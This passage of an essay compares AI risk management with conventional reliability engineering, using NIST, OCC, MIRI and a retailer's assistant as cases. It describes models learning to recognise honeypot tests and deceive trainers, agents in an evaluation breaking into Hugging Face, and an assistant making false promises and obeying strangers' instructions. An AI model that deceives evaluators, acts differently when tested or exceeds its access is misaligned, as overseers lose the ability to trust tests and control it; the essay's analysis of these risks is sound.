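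MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a 2025 article by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, calls predicting a model's capabilities before development "borderline impossible". If so, developers learn what a model can do only after they build it.

In September 2026, Stanford HAI announced research showing that benchmarks, the standard tests that rank models on safety, bias and reasoning, often fail to measure what they are supposed to. If a truthfulness benchmark penalized only false answers, for example, a model that refused to answer anything would get a perfect score. Buyers should therefore look at a few of the questions and the scoring rule before relying on a benchmark.

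### Why it produced an output

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's outputs by recording the numbers it computes as it processes a text, looking for patterns that correspond to ideas, and changing those patterns to see whether the output changes. They can explain some narrow behaviours this way, but the retailer couldn't rely on them to explain why the model wrote "three" instead of "one" in the email about a three-year guarantee.

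The model's own explanation may be another confabulation, so asking it is no substitute. Better records would help establish what the model received and did. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI systems, possibly by extending its log-management guidance to events in a model's life cycle. Records explained the double refund, but they might not explain the three-year guarantee.

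The MIRI article suggests that if a mature science of this kind let engineers predict an artificial mind's behaviour and alter its motives directly, the risk of catastrophe might fall by a factor of ten or a hundred. Its author doesn't expect anyone to master that science within the next few years. The factor is one person's rough guess, but it shows how much the case for safety depends on knowledge that engineers don't yet have.

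### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in normal work, from hidden failures, which they discover only when they need the part that failed. In the MIRI article's example, a driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not learn that the spare is flat until they need it. At the retailer, unanswered emails are an evident failure, while a broken alarm for unusual lookups is a hidden one.

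The main risk the article describes is that AI developers can turn the first kind into the second. Developers use "honeypot" tests, which place a model in a simulated situation where it would benefit from deceiving its trainers. If the model deceives them, the developer has learned something important. But if the developer then trains the model to pass the test, the model may become either honest or better at recognising tests.

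Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, half of which would deceive people in use. A good honeypot catches 45 of those 50, so 55 candidates pass and 9% of them are deceptive. If training on the honeypot has taught most of the deceptive models to recognise it, and it catches only 10, then 90 candidates pass and 44% of them are deceptive. The higher pass rate would look like progress, even though a larger share of the models that pass are deceptive.

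Nobody knows whether the real figures resemble these. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of training, and can also compare test results with logs from actual use. Tests can reveal behaviour that their designers didn't expect, as when agents taking part in an evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But that evaluation doesn't show how often the same agents would do something similar in an ordinary office.

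### Arguments for treating AI risk as ordinary risk

Grotto mainly argues that AI systems will work alongside and inside existing systems, so a separate framework would divide what engineers need to see together. The retailer's history supports him. The double refund, the disclosure to a neighbour and the problem of the separated couple all began in the software and rules around the model, so a specialist who examined only the model would have missed them.

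Bank supervision is a larger test of Grotto's presumption. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, has written a framework for examiners who evaluate how banks use AI in everyday business such as lending, payments and customer service. OCC (2026) lists 16 components, and most would be familiar to anyone who has supervised a bank's computers, such as privacy, vendor risk, operational resilience, cybersecurity and internal audit. One is called "Model Risk Management Extensions". The regulator has in effect adopted the presumption, at least for companies that use AI in ordinary business, but the framework is much less of a test for companies that build the models.

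Grotto also argues that many AI harms are old. Stanford HAI reports him saying that lenders' credit scores could discriminate by race or sex long before lenders used AI. This is true, and laws against discrimination apply whatever the lender uses. But an auditor can read a traditional scoring formula and see that it deducts points for a certain postcode. This is one of the best tools for managing the risk, and it doesn't work for neural networks, which aren't as legible.

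He accepts that there are gaps and wants NIST to find them first. He gives the example of software flaws, which security teams catalogue, rate and patch. In a machine-learning model, the weakness may be inherent in how the model learned its task. The retailer has had both kinds of flaw. Its programmer could repair the lookup that ignored flat numbers, but no patch will make the model reliably ignore instructions from strangers.

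Some safety engineers go further than Grotto and complain that AI developers neglect safety engineering. Their best example may be that developers, in their public documents, name nobody who can pause a deployment. Someone at a power station can order a shutdown, and the novelty of AI is a poor excuse for this omission because a developer could name such a person now without any advance in neural network science.

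### Arguments against the analogy

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* has an appendix listing 14 ways in which AI risks are new or greater than those of traditional software. Some are differences of degree. For example, training data can go out of date, but so can a printed leaflet. If a retailer shortens its guarantee and forgets to update its AI assistant's instructions, the assistant may give customers the old terms, just as last year's leaflet would.

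Other items are more serious. Developers find it harder to predict how large pre-trained models will fail, and testers may be unable to determine what to test. That is why the retailer's nightly tests missed the false promise of free installation. Someone testing a payment program, by contrast, could have worked through a list of its functions.

The appendix also lists five things that existing guidance couldn't do in January 2023, such as adequately managing harmful bias or comprehensively addressing attacks on machine learning. NIST's later attack catalogue fills much of the second gap, so the list is partly out of date. The appendix also suggests that organisations consider NIST's older security and privacy frameworks, so it can't fairly be quoted as rejecting borrowing from them.

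In their comment from Carnegie Mellon, Dzombak and colleagues stressed that an AI system's structure and state both keep changing. The retailer's payment software and database change too, but the software's maker can list the functions it has changed in an update, and the retailer can test those again. The model's developer can say what it meant to improve, but not which emails the new version will answer differently. Dzombak and colleagues nevertheless supported NIST's plan to manage AI risk as part of an organisation's wider risk management. They wanted people to stop tracing single causes to single effects and to expect that fixing one risk will probably create others.

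Writing a new framework specially for AI doesn't provide the missing knowledge about models. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the AI RMF, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard against which an organisation can have its management of AI certified. It finds a widening gap between all three and general-purpose or agentic AI. The paper is a preprint by a single author, but the reasons for the gap are easy to check. The ISO standard governs an organisation's processes, so a certificate wouldn't show what a model can do. The EU law assigns a system to a risk tier mainly by whether its intended purpose is on a list, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) cites research that traditional software risk management doesn't adequately address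 unpredictability and opacity. It also finds that newer methods often remain theoretical or specific to one field.

The MIRI article is the most pessimistic of these sources, and it also relies most on conventional engineering. It says that safety engineers usually have years of failure data and detailed causal models, while AI developers have benchmarks, and that traditional methods "mostly fail" for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people. It still applies the traditional standards. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was higher than three in a million. The article concludes that a mature industry facing a risk as large as the survey estimates would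 stop work at once.

The comparison has weak points, some of which he concedes. The survey figure covers the whole field over an unstated period, whereas industrial limits usually apply to one plant for one year. It also rests on opinions, while Compton's colleagues could calculate their answer from known physics. If the survey's 5% were 1,000 times too high, the corrected figure would still be about 17 times Compton's limit, but nobody can rule out a larger error.

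His complaint about residual risk doesn't depend on the survey. Refinery engineers tell decision-makers how much risk will remain after the planned safeguards, and he knew of no major AI developer that had published such an estimate. The retailer's director had one when she signed. A developer's estimate would be far less certain than hers, but publishing it would let outsiders ask what it was based on.

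These cases suggest that the burden of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. If the retailer wrongly treats false promises as an ordinary quality problem, it pays $18,000 to have some dishwashers installed and changes its procedure. A developer that wrongly treated help with biological weapons as an ordinary security problem might not get the chance to correct its procedure. For a risk like that, it seems reasonable to reverse Grotto's presumption and require whoever proposes the conventional method to show that it works.
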